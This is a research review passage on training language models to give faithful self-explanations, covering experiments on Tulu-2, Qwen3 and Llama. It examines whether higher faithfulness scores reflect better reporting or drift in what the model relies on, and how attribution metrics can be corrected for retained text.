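The experiments used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Tulu-2, a chat model. The models judged whether a tweet was positive or negative, judged whether one sentence followed from another, and sorted news headlines into four topics. Each training run used about 50,000 constructed explanations, plus 10,000 examples from the model's earlier training to preserve its other abilities. The loss on the constructed examples covered only the explanation, not the answer.

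To test an explanation, Doi and colleagues edited the text accordingly and asked the model again in a separate session. The explanation counted as faithful if the answer changed. These are the shares of faithful explanations before and after training:

| Style and model size | Tweets | Sentence pairs | Headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution, 7B | 0.120 → 0.300 | 0.199 → 0.457 | 0.248 → 0.199 |
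| Attribution, 13B | 0.140 → 0.255 | 0.177 → 0.299 | 0.185 → 0.281 |
| Redaction, 7B | 0.102 → 0.271 | 0.244 → 0.355 | 0.237 → 0.323 |
| Redaction, 13B | 0.110 → 0.204 | 0.317 → 0.306 | 0.149 → 0.265 |
| Counterfactual, 7B | 0.173 → 0.241 | 0.076 → 0.170 | 0.087 → 0.249 |
| Counterfactual, 13B | 0.303 → 0.595 | 0.243 → 0.192 | 0.049 → 0.417 |

The share rose in 15 of the 18 cases. The scores look low partly because, for many tweets, removing any one word leaves the answer unchanged, so even a perfect explanation fails the test. The tweet task has only two possible answers, so if removing any single word can flip the answer, removing the word that lowers confidence most will flip it. The constructed targets name that word, so their score is the maximum for naming one word. On a sample of training tweets, it was only 0.342 for the smaller model and 0.304 for the larger. Compared with those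 maximums, 0.300 and 0.255 are good results, provided that training did not change the maximums.

The attribution rows are the safest to compare before and after training. Doi and colleagues discarded explanations in the wrong form, and before training the models often made that mistake in the other two styles. From 5,000 tweets, the larger model produced 4,618 usable attribution explanations before training and 4,964 after. It produced 1,072 usable counterfactuals before training and 4,516 after, so its two counterfactual scores cover largely different sets of tweets.

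Attribution training also transferred best to new tasks. After the larger model learned to name influential words in tweets, its score rose by 0.072 on sentence pairs and 0.044 on headlines. Redaction and counterfactual training did not transfer reliably. When the prompt allowed any number of words, the larger model's attribution score on tweets rose from 0.234 to 0.435. Removing more words is more likely to change the model's answer, so Doi and colleagues also compared explanations of equal length. In that comparison, only attribution improved consistently.

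Training also transferred between explanation styles. On tweets, the larger model trained on attribution improved at redactions and counterfactuals, neither of which it had been trained on. The redaction result is weak because this model produced only 175 usable redactions from 5,000 tweets. The corresponding model for headlines produced only one usable redaction.

### Better reports or moved reliance

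A higher score can mean that the model has learned to report what it relies on. It can also mean that the model now relies on the words it was already naming. A third possibility is that its answers have become so unstable that removing almost any word flips them. Suppose the model is 90% confident that "I hate waking up early" is negative, and changes its answer when confidence falls below 50%. In these invented figures, the explanation fails the test before training and passes it in all three cases afterwards:

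| | Before | Learned to report | Reliance moved | Became unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence lost without "hate" | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Confidence lost without "early" | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Word the model names | hate | early | hate | hate |

Repeating the word-by-word removal on the same texts with the old and new models would distinguish the three possibilities. If the effects of removal stay the same and only the named word changes, the model has learned to report which words affect its decisions. If the crossed design shows that the old explanations do better on the new model than on the old one, the model's decisions have probably changed. Removing random words from the texts given to both models would then show whether the new one is just less stable.

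Doi and colleagues made none of these comparisons. They measured removal effects in the original model to build the targets, but did not compare them with the effects after training. They also found that the trained model named words like "not" and "hate" for tweets but "Iraq" and "Google" for headlines. This difference makes a memorised list unlikely, but is consistent with all three cases in the table.

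The paper's accuracy figures suggest that the decisions did change. After attribution training, the larger model classified 59.7% of headlines correctly, down from 81.5%, so it must have changed its answer on at least a fifth of them. Its accuracy fell from 81.4% to 65.3% on sentence pairs and rose from 71.2% to 78.8% on tweets. The paper nevertheless describes accuracy as not significantly changed. It is unknown how much of the gain in faithfulness came from changed answers.

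### Measuring the drift

Keeping the explained model fixed can rule out the possibility that training changed what it relies on. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of Qwen3-8B to explain another copy whose weights did not change. The inputs were multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: B". The trained copy had to predict whether the fixed copy's answer would change without the hint and, if so, what the new answer would be. It was exactly right 83.4% of the time, compared with 8.9% before training. A different model, Llama-3.1-8B, reached 58.1% after training on the same task.

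This is good evidence that a model can learn to report reliance. But the trained copy describes the fixed copy, so a user would have to get answers from the fixed copy and explanations from the trained one. If the trained copy also gives the answers, its behaviour may no longer match what it learned to describe.

In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) measured that drift. They trained a single model on explanations of its original behaviour, with a penalty for moving away from its original answers. Then they scored its explanations against its original and current behaviour. On questions with hints, the explanations matched the current behaviour 88% of the time and the original behaviour 78.5% of the time, even though all the training labels described the original.

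Without the penalty, the model instead described its behavior before training better than its current behavior. Its answers also drifted much further from the original model's. During training, its answers with and without the hint both matched the original's in about 54% of cases, compared with about 86% with the penalty.

A match between the explanations and current behaviour doesn't by itself show which followed the other. In another experiment, Guo and colleagues trained the model to give set answers to nonsense questions, without any explanations for them. For 90.5% of these questions, the model still correctly predicted what removing the hint would do. Because the training data had fixed the behaviour, the explanations here must have followed it.

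It is doubtful that the same happened in Tulu-2. Doi and colleagues used no such penalty, and they trained with LoRA, which freezes the model and trains a small set of added weights. They set the rank, which determines how many weights are added, to 64. In Guo and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-8B, explanations matched current behaviour no better than original behaviour at ranks up to 80, even with the penalty. The models and tasks differ, so only crossed scoring of the Tulu-2 models could show what happened there.

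Reinforcement learning has the same problem. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) inserted a word such as "secretly" into a question and rewarded the model for mentioning the word only if the word had changed its answer. After training, the correlation between the word changing the answer and the model mentioning it was 0.536 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.404 for Qwen3-8B.

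Cheah and colleagues determined only once, using the original model, which insertions mattered. They warn that part of the gain may come from the model's decisions drifting towards these labels, but they did not measure the drift. The paper is inconsistent about whether the final scores used the retrained model's decisions or the original's. Drift may have raised the scores if they used the retrained model's decisions, while a high score based on the original's would show only that the retrained model can describe what mattered to the original.

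Predicting the model's behaviour on complete, natural text avoids the problem of gaps in the input. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes giving an observer the model's answer to one question, with or without its explanation, and asking how the model will answer a related question. A faithful explanation should make the observer more accurate. Comparing the two conditions before and after retraining also helps identify a model that has merely become more predictable, since the observer would then predict it better even without the explanation. The comparison does not distinguish explanations that have become more accurate from a change in what the model relies on to match them, because either would make the explanations more useful to the observer.

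### Keeping equal amounts of text

Longer self-explanations have an advantage because they remove more words. Huang and Chan (2026) found in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that attribution maps can gain a similar advantage. Decoder-only models, such as Llama, generate text one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and each token can have its own map of the preceding text.

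Huang and Chan examined two existing measures that use the attribution scores as probabilities. Soft sufficiency keeps each word with a probability equal to its score, sets the other words' vectors to zero, and measures how much of the original prediction remains. Soft comprehensiveness removes each word with that probability and measures how much the prediction changes.

Suppose one map gives two words scores of 0.64 and 0.04, and another gives them 0.80 and 0.20. Both maps rank the words the same way, but the first keeps 0.68 words on average and the second keeps 1.00. The second will usually look more sufficient only because more of the text is left. On film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, random scores kept 80 words on average, while integrated gradients kept 18. Random scores also had better soft sufficiency, 0.132 against 0.089.

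The correction raises every score $s_i$ in a text of $m$ words to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that each map keeps the same expected share $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_i^{\alpha}=\pi .$$

With $\pi=0.5$, the first map in the example needs $\alpha=0.5$, which turns its scores into 0.80 and 0.20. The two maps then get the same result, as they should. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and summarise the curve by its area.

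After this correction, random scores ranked last of nine methods for sufficiency on film reviews with both models tested. The comprehensiveness results were less convincing, because random scores still ranked first with one of the models on short film-review sentences. Equal retention makes the comparison fairer, but it can't guarantee that an informative map will score well.

The correction is useful for comparing a network before and after retraining because an explanation loss can change the size of the scores as well as their order. If retraining raises the average score, the test keeps more words, and soft sufficiency improves even if the ranking is the same. Using the same $\pi$ for both networks removes this advantage. It does not correct for differences in robustness to missing words, so each network also needs a random map at the same $\pi$ as a baseline.

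A score of zero stays at zero whatever power it is raised to, so a map with nonzero scores for only 30% of the words can never keep more than 30% of them. If retraining makes the maps this sparse, the old and new networks can be compared only at values of $\pi$ that both networks' maps can reach.
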